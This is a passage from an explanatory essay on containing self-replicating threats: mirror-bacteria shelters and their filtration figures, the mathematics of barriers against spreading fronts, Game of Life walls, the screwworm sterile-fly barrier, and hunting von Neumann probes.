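The most detailed design of this kind is Horn's shelter, meant for a world in which mirror bacteria have spread through soil, water and air. It is a plastic bubble inside a garage, barn or warehouse. A fan draws outdoor air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole.

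Engineers measure such filtering in logs. One log removes 90 per cent of the particles, two logs remove 99 per cent, and each further log removes nine tenths of what remains. Horn wants 14 logs, so that no more than one particle in 10¹⁴ gets through. He starts with the highest concentration of bacteria he found recorded in dust storms, about 10 million per cubic metre of air, and assumes that it lasts all year. Four people who use 160 cubic metres of air a day would then draw in around 6 × 10¹¹ bacteria in a year, which he rounds up to 10¹². Filtering at 14 logs would keep the chance of even one getting through in that year below 1 per cent.

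The best evidence that filters can do this comes from Cold War factories, which had to remove plutonium dust from the air they released. In tests at Los Alamos, filters in series achieved 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. Horn is fairly certain that the same method can reach 14, but this is an extrapolation, and the hundredfold difference from the tested average matters a great deal. The table applies his worst-case concentrations to the main ways into the shelter. The last column is calculated from his figures, plus an assumption that the inhabitants use eight litres of treated water a day.

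| Way in | Bacteria arriving | Reduction | Expected to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, at the design target | 1.6 billion a day | 14 logs | one in 170 years |
| Air, at the Los Alamos average | 1.6 billion a day | 12 logs | one in 20 months |
| Air, at the Los Alamos worst | 1.6 billion a day | 10 logs | one every six days |
| Badly polluted water, sterilised by heat | 800 billion a day | 10 logs | 80 a day |
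| One hour outside in a protective suit | 17 million | 4.7 logs | about 330 |
| A litre of unfiltered air | 10,000 | none | 10,000 |

Horn acknowledges that heat may not be enough for very dirty water, although he thinks it could achieve a reduction of well over 10 logs. He recommends drawing water from old aquifers, which surface water can take more than a century to reach in significant amounts.

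Going outside is harder. The best suit he found reduces exposure by a factor of just over 50,000. He says an hour outside would require a factor of only 10 million, but at his assumed concentration that would still let in one or two bacteria. His own 1 per cent standard would require a factor of about 1 billion. He hopes to close the gap with tunnels full of vaporised hydrogen peroxide, a method laboratories use to move germ-free animals between cages.

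The last row shows why pressure matters more than another filter. A litre of outdoor air blowing in through a tear would carry as many bacteria as the filters are supposed to let through in 1.7 million years. Horn consulted a professor of cleanroom engineering, who thought particles could not get through the walls while the pressure inside is higher. Horn's own calculations for a hole half a millimetre wide agree, but he found no experiments that test positive pressure to this standard. Wind can also push on a wall with more than 100 pascals, enough to overcome the pressure inside, so the bubble stands inside another building.

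A power failure would leave every hole unprotected at once. Florin, a commenter on the post, described a battery controller failing, after which the pressure drops and bacteria drift in. Horn proposed backup power and manual controls. If a shelter has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing pressure while it has a hole, its chance of surviving the year is at most about 95 per cent, whether its filters achieve 14 logs or 20.

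Florin also asked about leaks between the filters and their housing. Horn first answered that the fan sits at the inner end of the air supply, so any leak in the duct sucks clean air out of the room. This guards against leaks through the duct's walls, but it doesn't stop dirty air inside the duct from going around a filter. Horn later suggested buying housings certified for low leakage. That does address the problem, though certified parts could be scarce in an emergency, when people might have to make shelters out of whatever they had.

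### What it would cost

The filters are one of the cheaper parts. Horn estimates that they cost $3,900 with their ducts, compared with $10,300 for the bubble and $12,000 for solar panels and batteries in a sunny place. He thinks removing one filter would cut the total cost by less than 5 per cent, so there is little reason to settle for a weaker system.

With water, waste disposal, food, a suit and a hydrogen peroxide generator, his estimate comes to $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each for the first year. This is probably too low for anyone who has to rely on the shelter, because it includes only one suit for all six people and leaves out labour and the well that his plan for safe water depends on. The first commercial version, without food, power or suits, was expected to sell for $39,000 and hold up to four people.

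Many small shelters would also limit the harm from a leak better than one large shelter. A sealed city of a million people would need 250,000 times as much air as a shelter for four. At the same concentration and with the same 14 logs of filtration, about four bacteria would get in every day, and each could threaten the whole city. If the million people lived in separate four-person shelters, the same four bacteria would get in each day, but each would endanger only the people in one shelter. The city could add another two filters at little cost, but everyone in it would still be exposed to any other flaw in its walls.

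### Pressurising ordinary houses

Most people would not have a bubble. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by a specialist who has tested thousands of buildings for leaks, explains how they might convert their homes given about two weeks' warning. A fan would blow air into the house through a filter that removes 99.999 per cent of fine particles (5 logs). The specialist thinks a pressure of about 25 pascals would keep wind from pushing unfiltered air into most houses, though windy places may need more.

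Older American houses would probably be difficult to pressurise. An average house in the north-eastern United States leaks about 113 cubic metres of air a minute in a standard test at 50 pascals. By the usual rule for leakage, keeping it at 25 pascals would take about 72 cubic metres a minute. Household heating and cooling fans move between 23 and 57, and less through a dense filter. Careful sealing usually reduces the leakage by a quarter to a third, after which only the strongest fans would be enough. The manual therefore suggests sealing off part of a very leaky house and pressurising that.

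Houses built to the very airtight Passive House standard leak only 8 to 23 cubic metres a minute in the same test. Their ventilation systems normally have one fan that blows air in and another that blows it out. The specialist expects that reversing the second fan would pressurise many of these houses enough, but says this still needs field tests.

Even a perfectly pressurised house would offer much less protection than Horn's shelter. At his dust-storm concentration, a 5-log filter would leave 100 bacteria in each cubic metre, and a person breathing 20 cubic metres a day would inhale about 2,000. The house would be safe only if outdoor air carried far fewer bacteria than in his dust storm, or if people could fight off small numbers of them. Nobody knows how many bacteria the air would carry or how many a person could fight off, so an adequate shelter could be anything from a sealed living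 room to something better than anyone has tested.

### Testing a shelter, and living in one

Florin doubted that anyone could test a shelter, because people already carry bacteria and a single one that gets in would be almost impossible to find. Horn replied that engineers can test with inert particles of the right size instead, because filters and walls block them in the same way. This works well for showing a reduction of 5 or 6 logs, but 14 is much harder. To be 95 per cent sure that a system passes no more than one particle in 10¹⁴, testers would have to send in 3 × 10¹⁴ and detect none getting through. At the dust-storm concentration and Horn's rate of airflow, that would take about 500 years.

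They could use much denser clouds of particles, or test each filter separately and multiply the results. But multiplying assumes the filters fail independently, which a test of the whole system ought to check. Horn planned to build his first unit in early 2025 and start with simpler questions, such as whether it could hold a steady pressure while people used it. Nobody seems to have tested a complete shelter to 14 logs.

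Even a shelter that works may not keep its inhabitants alive for long. They can store food for a year or more, but then they have to grow it in sealed buildings or collect it from outside. Filters, fans and batteries wear out, and the factories that make replacements would need protection too. Florin thought a few hundred or a few thousand shelters could gain only a few months, unless millions of people had equipment and training before the disaster. Another commenter thought some existing antibiotics should still work on infected people, so the main danger was to the food supply, which a shelter does not protect.

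Horn accepts much of this. He would rather the world prevented mirror bacteria, and he compares his shelters to lifeboats, which are worth carrying even if they do not save everyone. He would count it as a success if 70 per cent of the shelters worked in a crisis. He also expects people to use them only until someone finds a way to make life outside possible again. By his figures, trips outside limit how long people could rely on the shelters. One hour outdoors in his best protective suit would expose someone to more bacteria than the filters, if they met their target, would let through in 50,000 years.

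## Building a barrier ahead of a moving front

A shelter protects only what is inside it. A more ambitious approach is to enclose the replicators, building the barrier far enough out to finish it before the front arrives. Whether this can work depends mainly on how fast the defender builds relative to the front's speed, and on whether the replicators are spreading over a surface or through open space.

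### How fast the wall has to grow

Suppose that replicators fill a circle of radius *r* and that the front moves outward at speed *v*. The defender marks out a larger circle of radius *R* around the same centre and builds a wall along it. The wall is 2π*R* long and the front arrives after a time (*R* − *r*)/*v*, so the building rate has to be at least

2π*v* × *R*/(*R* − *r*).

The last factor is always greater than 1, but a distant enough circle brings it as close to 1 as the defender likes. Any rate above 2π*v* is therefore enough, however large the outbreak is when building starts. The defender pays for a low rate in lost territory. At 10 per cent above 2π*v*, the wall has to stand at 11*r* and encloses 121 times the original area. At twice 2π*v*, it can stand at 2*r* and encloses only four times the area. (These estimates, and those for a globe and for open space below, are simple arithmetic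 and not published results.)

If replicators drift outward at Freitas's wind speed of 10 metres per second, the circumference of the front grows by 2π*v*, or 63 metres, every second. A defender who starts building when the front has a radius of 65 km, and builds 10 per cent faster than the circumference grows, has 18 hours to complete 4,500 km of wall.

On a globe the required building rate can be lower, because circles around the outbreak stop getting longer a quarter of the way round. A wall there would be 40,000 km long, and the front would take about 12 days to reach it, so building 40 metres a second would be enough. But the defender would lose half the planet. A wall farther away could be built more slowly still, but it would protect a smaller area, eventually only a small refuge on the far side.

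In open space the wall becomes a shell with an area of 4π*R*², and the defender has to build area at a rate of

4π*R*²*v*/(*R* − *r*).

A very distant shell no longer helps, because its area grows with the square of the distance while the time available to build it grows only in proportion to the distance. The required building rate is lowest for a shell of radius 2*r*, at 16π*rv*, where *r* is the front's current radius and *v* is its speed. Because *r* increases as the front expands, this minimum rate rises without limit the longer the defender waits.

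For a fleet of von Neumann probes whose front moves at 0.017*c* and has travelled 10 light-years, each year of delay adds about 8.5 square light-years to the area the barrier must cover. This rate rises by the same amount with every further 600 years of delay. A patrolled shell would be more practical than a solid wall, but it has the same area to cover. The rate eventually levels off because the galaxy's stars lie in a disc. Once the front has outgrown the disc's thickness, the defender needs only a ring-shaped wall around it, and the rate stays at 2π*v* times the thickness. For a disc 1,000 light-years thick, that is over 100 square light-years a year, assuming that no probe leaves the disc and re-enters it beyond the wall.

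### The best shape for the wall

A circular barrier wastes effort because the defender completes all of it before the front touches any of it. Building each stretch just before the front arrives takes less effort. The mathematician Alberto Bressan posed the general problem in 2007, with forest fires in mind. A fire spreads over a plane at speed 1 in every direction, and a builder adds wall at a rate λ. The wall can have any shape and is permanent, and the fire can't cross it. The problem is to find the values of λ for which the builder can stop the fire.

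Any building rate λ above 2 is enough, and 2 is less than a third of the 2π that a circle needs. In *A Lower Bound on The Blob*, Schmidt (2026) describes two teams that start from the same point on the edge of the fire and build in opposite directions, each at a rate of λ/2. They slant the wall outward just enough to stay level with the fire, so the cosine of the angle between the wall and the outward direction is 2/λ. The two arms are logarithmic spirals that meet on the far side, and the finished wall is shaped like a teardrop.

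When λ is close to 2, the arms run almost straight outward and take a very long time to meet. The tip of the teardrop is e^(2π/√(λ² − 4)) times as far from the centre as the fire's original edge. The table, calculated from that formula, compares the teardrop with a circular wall.

| Building rate, as a multiple of the front's speed | Farthest point lost with a teardrop | Farthest point lost with a circle |
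|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 18,000 *r* | cannot close |
| 2.5 | 66 *r* | cannot close |
| 3 | 17 *r* | cannot close |
| 4 | 6.1 *r* | cannot close |
| 7 | 2.6 *r* | 9.8 *r* |
| 10 | 1.9 *r* | 2.7 *r* |

At a rate of 2.1, an outbreak one kilometre in radius would reach 18,000 km, nearly to the opposite side of the Earth, before the wall closed. To save much of a planet, a defender needs a rate of at least 3 or 4. Schmidt also describes a refinement that starts with a straight wall and loses less ground.

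The required building rate also depends on the terrain and on how the builders are organised. A single team building one continuous spiral must build more than 2.614 times as fast as the fire spreads. Others had already shown that such a spiral works above this speed, and Bianchini and Zizza (2025) proved in *Existence of spiral strategies for blocking fire spreading* that none works at or below it. Splitting the workforce into two teams therefore lowers the required total rate by almost a quarter. If a coastline already confines the fire to half of the plane, any rate above the fire's own speed is enough.

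Bressan conjectured that no barrier of any shape can stop the fire at rates of 2 or below. For almost twenty years, the best proof ruled out only rates up to 1. Schmidt raised that bound to 1.5 in September 2026, and about six weeks later *On the Minimum Speed for a Fire Blocking Problem* (Bressan and Talamini, 2026) raised it to 1.626. Nobody knows whether a fire can be stopped at rates between 1.626 and 2, and there is a standing prize for the answer.

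The core of the newest proof is short. If the burned area is *A*, its boundary is at least 2√(π*A*) long, because a circle is the shortest way to enclose a given area. By time *t* at most λ*t* of that boundary can be wall, and the fire advances freely along the rest, so

d*A*/d*t* ≥ 2√(π*A*) − λ*t*.

When λ is at most π/2, or about 1.57, this forces the area to keep growing in proportion to *t*². To extend the result to 1.626, Bressan and Talamini compare the fire at two times. Any wall standing at the earlier time is still in the same place at the later one, and that place can't be ideal for both. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with suggesting the simpler estimate and the shape used in the comparison, a weighted double soap bubble.

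By the same argument, no shell of any shape can contain the replicators in open space if the defender builds at 4π*rv* or less. (This extension is again simple arithmetic and not a published result.) A better design might cut the build rate needed for a spherical shell by up to three quarters, but the required rate would still rise with *r*.

On the plane, it is still unknown whether it helps to build walls that the fire will later surround. Bressan and Talamini prove that if the whole wall is one closed loop, the building rate must exceed 2. The fire can reach the last gap in the loop by a route no longer than half the loop, so the builder must lay more than two metres of wall for every metre that the fire travels. Any plan that works at a rate below 2 must therefore include extra walls that serve only to delay the fire.

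Delaying walls help in a related problem. In *Geometric Firefighting in the Half-plane*, Kim, Klein and colleagues (2019) studied a builder who extends a straight horizontal barrier in both directions while a fire runs along it. The builder needs a speed of 2 without extra walls, but 1.8772 is enough with short vertical walls carefully placed in the fire's way. They note that this doesn't disprove Bressan's conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the required speed could fall by at most about 19 per cent, which matters much less than whether the replicators are on a surface or in space.

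### Defenders on a grid

The firefighter problem, which Hartnell introduced in 1995, is a step-by-step version of the same question. In each step, the defenders permanently protect a fixed number of points on a grid, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning point.

On a square grid where each point has four neighbours, two defenders a step can stop a fire that starts at one point. This takes eight steps, and 18 points burn. Develin and Hartke (2004), in *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher*, used a computer to prove that 18 is the fewest possible. They also report Fogarty's result that two defenders a step can contain any finite fire, however large. This corresponds to the rule that a rate above 2π*v* works for every *r*. The rate can't be much lower, because *3/2 Firefighters are not enough* (2010) shows that an average of 1.5 defenders a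 step is insufficient. If the fire can also spread diagonally, four defenders a step can stop it, but *The Pyro game* (2021) proves that three cannot.

In three dimensions, five defenders a step are needed to contain a fire that starts at a single point, and no fixed number is enough for every finite fire. Develin and Hartke prove this by looking at the front within one eighth of the grid. With *f* defenders a step, a front of more than ½(*f* − 1)(*f* − 2) points gains at least *f* new points in the next step. Ten defenders can therefore never catch up with a front of 37 points, nor 100 with a front of 4,852. The critical size grows roughly with the square of the number of defenders, which agrees with the estimate for a shell, where the area of the front grows with *r*² and the building rate with *r*.

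Develin and Hartke conjecture that in three dimensions the number of defenders would have to grow at least roughly in proportion to time. Their results are even worse for a defender who wants to save only part of a bounded space. If a fire starts in one corner of a cube with 10,000 points along each side, with one defender per step, the best plan they describe walls off the opposite corner and saves about 2.4 million points out of a trillion. No plan could save more than about 450 million, or 0.045 per cent.

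### What an adaptive replicator changes

Intelligence alone would not help the fire in these models escape, because it already spreads everywhere it can at full speed. Choosing where to spread under the same rules could only make it spread less, and a wall that contains the whole fire also contains anything that spreads less. Schmidt's proof uses this fact by replacing the fire with a "vine" that grows only along a few straight lines and along any wall it touches, then showing that even the vine escapes when λ is 1.5.

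A fire's choice of where to spread matters more when the fire is slow. Develin and Hartke suggested a game in which the fire can spread to only a limited number of neighbours in each step but chooses which ones. The Pyro game models such a slow, intelligent fire.

An adaptive replicator is dangerous because it can change its speed, and the teardrop depends on knowing the front's speed. Suppose the defender builds at three times the front's speed, and the front speeds up by half once the arms are partly built. Each arm can then only run straight outward to stay ahead, and the two never meet. A replicator directed by an intelligence could deliberately spread slowly until the defender had committed to a plan, then speed up.

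The replicator could also send copies over the wall. Each new outbreak beyond it needs its own wall, built at more than twice the front's speed, so ten outbreaks of the same size need ten times the workforce. Walls around small outbreaks close quickly, so it makes sense to keep patrols outside the main wall to find outbreaks while they are small. Attacking the builders might be even easier for the replicator, but the models don't include builders and so leave out this possibility.

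These results also depend heavily on the assumption that walls last forever. If each stretch has to be renewed after a time *L*, a defender who builds at rate λ can keep at most a length λ*L* standing. At 20 metres a second and a lifetime of one week, that is about 12,000 km. A defender who waits until the outbreak needs a longer wall than this can no longer contain it, even on a surface.

### Cleared strips

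Instead of building a wall, the defender could remove whatever the replicators feed on from a strip ahead of the front, as firefighters cut a firebreak. This avoids the danger that the replicators will eat the wall, but it is a great deal of work. Take a strip one kilometre wide around a circle 130 km in radius. At Freitas's figure of 10 kg of living matter per square metre, the defender would have to clear about 8 million tonnes. If the front is 65 km away and moving at wind speed, there are less than two hours to do it. (This and the following estimates are simple arithmetic.)

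The wind would also carry a replicator across that strip in 100 seconds. A strip starves only those replicators that have to feed on the way, so the width needed depends on how far they can drift. If drifting distances follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 km, the pass fraction of a strip of width *w* is e^(−*w*/10 km). The strip must then be about 320 km wide to leave only a 1 per cent chance that any of a trillion drifting replicators gets across. Large deserts are about that wide, and deserts and oceans might serve as ready-made strips.

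The strip must be far wider if a few replicators travel much farther than the rest. If the share that drifts beyond a distance *w* falls only as 1/*w*², meeting the same standard requires a strip 100 million km wide. A defender therefore needs to know about the rare long journeys, which are the hardest to measure.

Clearing a strip of plants would not starve Freitas's grey dust, which builds itself from air, or his grey lichens, which build themselves from rock. A strip would also do little against von Neumann probes, which are designed to cross the empty space between stars.

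### Walls in the Game of Life

Everything so far assumes that a perfect wall can exist. Conway's Game of Life is a good place to test that assumption because its physics is completely known. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are. Some patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so a pattern could in principle run a very intelligent defence.

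In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) imagined a grid 10³⁰ cells wide in which a designer controls only one corner, 10²⁰ cells wide, and the rest starts at random. He asked whether the designer could choose a corner pattern that eventually turns the whole grid into a giant smiley face. Richard Kennaway pointed out that no pattern can do so in every possible surrounding, because the opposite corner might contain the same pattern upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then keep that symmetry forever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint changed the question to require success in at least 99 per cent of surroundings.

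Kennaway's argument rules out conquest but not defence, since two identical patterns could each hold their own half. Defence depends on whether anyone can build what one commenter called a "wall gadget", which protects everything on one side from anything on the other.

In Conway's Game of Life, the usual candidate for a barrier is an "eater", a small stable pattern that absorbs gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid). In the LessWrong discussion *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, several people doubted that rows of eaters would protect anything for long. Eaters work only against a few kinds of collision from particular directions, and a pattern must take down its barrier before it can expand. One commenter was fairly sure that an impermeable wall is impossible but knew of no proof. Another guessed that robust structures might exist if they were extremely large,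 slow and intelligent.

Later experiments support the doubts about simple walls. In September 2025, a member of a forum for Life enthusiasts reported in the thread *Unproven conjectures* that one or two gliders can destroy every stable pattern that arises naturally from random starts. The member offered an 80-cell pattern as a possible exception, but a month later somebody destroyed it with two gliders. These results come from hobbyists' computer searches and cover only motionless patterns that nothing repairs, so they provide little evidence about a wall that detects damage and rebuilds itself.

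Such a wall would need its defences in place before an attack, because any warning would arrive at about the same time as the attack. Nothing can travel through empty space in Life faster than half a cell per step horizontally or vertically, and some very simple patterns reach that speed.

There is also a proof that containment fails completely in at least one setting. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022) describes a repeating background pattern called köynnös. Any change to a finite number of its cells spreads at one column per step, the fastest any influence can travel in Life. An outbreak and a finite wall around it together form a finite change, so no such wall can contain it. Köynnös is very unlikely to arise by chance over a large area, but it shows that containment cannot be guaranteed in arbitrary surroundings.

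Random surroundings are much easier to handle. They soon settle into "ash", a scatter of small stable or blinking patterns. By one commenter's estimate, a random area 10⁶⁰ cells wide would contain every pattern that fits in a box of 20 by 20 cells, but probably nothing large enough to be intelligent. Enthusiasts have looked for a machine that can clear this ash, and by October 2021 one of them thought a success rate above 99 per cent was possible. Random surroundings differ from arbitrary ones much as an accidental outbreak differs from a directed one.

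Perfect walls do exist under slightly different rules. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) studies a version in which a cell turns on with two neighbours and stays on with two to five. Some stable patterns in this version, the smallest six cells square, survive every disturbance. A box made of them can contain an explosion that would otherwise grow forever, or keep one out. Whether a perfect wall is possible therefore seems to depend on the physics, and nobody has answered the question for machines made of atoms.

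### The sterile-fly barrier against screwworm

Drexler remarked in his 1986 warning about grey goo that people already have enough trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. The nearest thing to a real standing barrier against a replicator targets another fly, the New World screwworm. A female can lay 3,000 eggs, and the larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals.

The barrier consists of screwworm flies that are bred in factories, sterilised with radiation and dropped from aircraft. The Spokesman-Review's *US’s screwworm fix is still a year away, risking more spread* explains that females typically mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. Because the released flies cannot breed, they are defenders that do not replicate.

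As with Freitas's defenders, a force of sterile males that wipes out a sparse wild population can fail against a dense one. Suppose, for illustration, that a wild population would grow fivefold in each generation, and that wild and sterile males compete equally for mates. The population then shrinks only if sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than four to one. With 100 million sterile males in every generation, 20 million wild males fall below 200,000 in five generations, but 30 million grow to about 45 million in two.

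This worked for decades. Sterile flies cleared the screwworm from the United States in 1966 and ended a flare-up in Florida in 2017, and a joint US–Panamanian commission kept up a permanent barrier in the Darién jungle of eastern Panama. *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (Reuters, 2026) describes how the barrier failed. The screwworm broke through in early 2023, and by late February there were about 800 cases in Darién. In April the commission decided to raise production from 20 million flies a week to 100 million, but the factory took 19 months to reach that rate.

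| Date | Sterile flies produced each week | Where the screwworm had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 20 million | Darién, Panama |
| November 2024 | 100 million | Chiapas, southern Mexico |
| June 2026 | 100 million | Texas |
| November 2026 | 150 million | most of Mexico, with 120 cases in the United States |

Experts recommend 500 million sterile flies a week, the number that earlier eradication campaigns used. The commission had been warning since 2023 that the screwworm was moving north. But neither the United States nor Mexico announced plans for a new factory until 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S., Mexico inaugurate sterile fly plant in Chiapas in cross-border screwworm fight*. The Mexican factory opened in June 2026, and the one in Texas should start production in spring 2027.

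The front took more than three years to cover the roughly 3,000 km from Darién to southern Texas, advancing about 2.5 km a day. The defenders knew the threat and had a proven method, but they still fell behind because they could not expand production quickly enough. Replicators drifting at Freitas's wind speed would move about 350 times faster than this front.

They also lost the best place for a barrier. Panama's border with Colombia is about 340 km long, while the US-Mexico border is about 3,100 km. Twenty million flies a week had already proved too few for the shorter border, and covering the longer one at the same density would take about 180 million a week, by a rough calculation that assumes strips of equal depth. A front that gets past a narrow neck of land can therefore take several times as much effort to stop. This doesn't happen in Bressan's problem, where the plane is the same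 everywhere and the required building rate doesn't depend on where the builder starts.

In February 2026 the US Department of Agriculture moved the sterile fly releases north to create a buffer extending about 80 km into Texas along the border with the Mexican state of Tamaulipas. FreshPlaza's *USDA shifts sterile fly program to protect U.S. border from screwworm* reported that the nearest active case was then about 320 km from the border. The first American case followed on 3 June. The front had advanced no more slowly than its average pace since Darién, so the buffer does not seem to have delayed it much. The United States had also closed the border to Mexican cattle in May 2025, but this did not keep the screwworm out.

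All the sterile flies now go to northern Mexico and the United States, and much of the country behind the front has to rely on surveillance and treatment. The plan is to stop the advance first and then work back south. Reuters reports that some experts expect the return to Panama to take up to a decade, and the sterile flies will have to keep arriving every week until then.

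## Hunting and policing self-replicating probes

A barrier in open space has to cover more area with every year of delay, and von Neumann probes are built to cross empty space. A defender could instead send armed probes to hunt down the replicators. The idea comes from an early-1980s debate about whether extraterrestrial civilisations exist.

### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Tipler's argument that we are alone depends on how easily a single probe could fill the galaxy. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes?* quotes his plan, in which each probe carries a universal constructor, a machine that can build any device if it has the materials and instructions. Each probe launches copies of itself at the nearest stars. He thought they would cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years.

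Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that such machines are too dangerous to build. They feared that a mutated probe might destroy its makers, or break every limit on its copying and turn all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives their estimate that this conversion would take about 150 generations. Tipler's plan needs only about 38 doublings to put a probe at every star, and the rest of the growth would come from probes that keep copying themselves after they arrive.

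Sagan and Newman concluded that any prudent civilisation would see the danger of self-replicating probes and not build them. Kipping (2026) reports in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that they also suggested some civilisations had built machines that prey on von Neumann probes.

They need this second suggestion because restraint works only if every civilisation shows it. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrained would be about one in 23,000. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that a civilisation doesn't make decisions as a single mind, so once its technology is good enough, a few people could launch a fleet illegally.

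*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) offers more ordinary reasons for restraint. A civilisation would learn little from visiting thousands of similar dim stars, and it might reasonably fear what a vast number of intelligent machines would do. These reasons make each civilisation more likely to hold back, but a single exception could still fill the galaxy with probes. A police force would reduce that risk, provided that it caught the exception.

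### Wiley's reply

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, complained that this old exchange had led later researchers to leave self-copying probes out of their models. He estimated how many should be in the Solar System by multiplying four numbers:

- the societies that have ever existed, counting each colonised star separately (100,000 to 10 billion)
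- the fraction of them that launch probes (at least a tenth)
- the missions that each one launches (one to ten)
- the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

The estimate ranges from 100 to 100 billion probes. All four inputs are guesses. The second, the share of societies that launch probes, assumes that some do, which Sagan and Newman denied. With the lowest values for the other three inputs, the expected number falls below one if fewer than one society in 1,000 launches probes.

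Wiley also thought the danger was exaggerated. He argued that good engineering could keep copying errors very rare, and that an intelligent probe would notice if one of its offspring was harmfully abnormal. He said that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans devouring the galaxy, we shouldn't expect advanced probes to do it either. But he set aside probes deliberately built to devour everything, because neither side in the debate had them in mind. Those probes are the most important case for containment, and their intelligence would make them harder to stop.

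Wiley's best argument answers a 2005 suggestion by Chyba and Hand that some probes would mutate into predators and hold back the rest. He argued that predators on Earth can catch their prey because the prey rest and don't spend their lives running outward from one point at full speed, as probes mostly do. A predator can hardly intercept a probe between the stars, and it also has to stop to copy itself. Predators that arise east of the home world never catch the probes heading west.

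Predators can protect the region behind them, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. If enough predators arose on all sides, they could confine the expansion completely. Wiley thought it very unlikely that so many would arise by mutation, but the builders of a police force can put hunters wherever they want them.

Hunters would have to stay in place after containing the probes. In Geoffrey Landis's model of colonization, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of trying to expand further, and expansion eventually stops inside a shell of colonies that don't try. When Wiley let colonies die or occasionally change policy, expansion leaked through the shell and could go on to fill the space. A shell of hunters would leak in the same way unless something replaced the ones that failed.

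### What a police fleet would need

Speed matters most if the hunters start late. Suppose that they leave from the same place as the replicators, a time *T* later, and that the two fronts move at speeds *v*(h) and *v*(r). The hunters catch up at a distance of

*v*(h) × *v*(r) × *T* / (*v*(h) − *v*(r)).

Take a replicator front moving at 0.017*c*, as in the earlier example with 10-light-year hops and 500 years of building at each stop. If the hunters' front is 10 per cent faster and they start 10,000 years late, they catch up about 1,800 light-years out. If they start a million years late, they would need 180,000 light-years, and the galaxy isn't that big. (These figures and the others in this part are simple arithmetic, not published estimates.)

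Hunters could advance faster by making longer hops. With hops of 100 light-years, their front moves at 0.067*c*, and they make up their 10,000-year delay within about 220 light-years. Wiley objects that hunters who stop less often can overtake the replicators in only one direction, because there are too few hunters to cover the rest. They could solve this by sending a few copies ahead and building the others afterwards. Each stop would then have to supply hunters for about 1,000 times as many stars, which takes ten more doublings. At 500 years per doubling, the hunters covering every star would trail the leaders by 5,000 years but move just as fast. But the replicators could use the same method, so a late start is very hard to make up if both sides have equal technology.

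Stationing hunters in advance is much easier. A replicator that reaches a star stays there until it has built its first copies. A hunter based at a distance *D* detects the arrival after *D*/*c* and takes a further *D*/*v* to get there at speed *v*. If the hunter travels at 0.1*c* and the replicator takes 500 years to build its first copies, the hunter arrives in time only if its base is within 45 light-years. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth, and at that density each base could cover about 1,400 stars. The galaxy would need about 180 million bases, and somewhat more in practice because their territories would have to overlap. If the replicator needed only 50 years, the distance would shrink to 4.5 light-years, and almost every star would need its own hunters.

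The hunters also have to detect arriving probes. Ellery cites estimates by the engineer Robert Zubrin that the X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable from only about one light-year away, but the radio waves from a probe braking with a magnetic sail would be detectable from about 1,000 light-years. A coasting probe emits neither signal. A police force could therefore do well only against replicators that use magnetic brakes.

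Fast probes give less warning because they follow closely behind the light from their own launch. For a launch 10 light-years away, the warning is 90 years at 0.1*c*, 10 years at 0.5*c* and 37 days at 0.99*c*. In an extreme example in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a vessel's signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before the vessel. An interceptor would have to predict the vessel's path exactly to hit it, and the vessel could prevent this by steering unpredictably. Scattering debris across its likely route might still work.

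Somebody also has to build the 180 million bases and keep them working for as long as anyone might launch a replicator, perhaps billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher could in principle send that many probes from home, but the probes would wear out. Hunters could solve this problem by building their own replacements from local material, but that would make them von Neumann probes too. Like Marlow's superswarm, they would be a second expanding system, armed and spread across the galaxy, so anyone who feared the original replicators would have good reason to fear the hunters as well.

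### Deadly probes

Such a fleet might also attack civilisations. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviews possible explanations for the lack of any sign of extraterrestrials, including "deadly probes", machines that seek out and destroy other civilisations. The best-known fictional examples are the Berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's novels. A civilisation might release such probes by accident, or send them to remove rivals before they become dangerous.

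Ellery derives the second motive from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He argues that if two civilisations know nothing about each other and will meet only once, each should try to destroy the other. This holds only if the attack is likely to succeed with little loss to the attacker. Self-copying weapons do not obviously meet these conditions, since a mutated copy could return and attack its makers, and a surviving victim might send weapons of its own. Fear can lead a civilisation to build such machines, but *A Less Terrifying Universe?* treats fear of them as a reason not to.

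Deadly probes and a police force could use the same hardware. They differ in what they attack, so it may be hard for an observer to tell them apart until they attack something. A police force that destroys only self-replicating machines would have had no reason to attack Earth so far.

Our survival doesn't rule out deadly probes either, at least if they look for radio signals. People have been broadcasting for about a century, so a probe that travels at 0.1*c* could have detected our signals and arrived by now only if it started within about nine light-years, a region with roughly a dozen stars.

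### Forgan's predators and prey

Forgan tested whether predators would reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model in mathematical biology of how predators and prey affect each other's numbers. At each star, *R* is the number of prey probes and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands:

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP* + prey arriving − prey leaving

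d*P*/d*t* = *gRP* − *mP* + predators arriving − predators leaving

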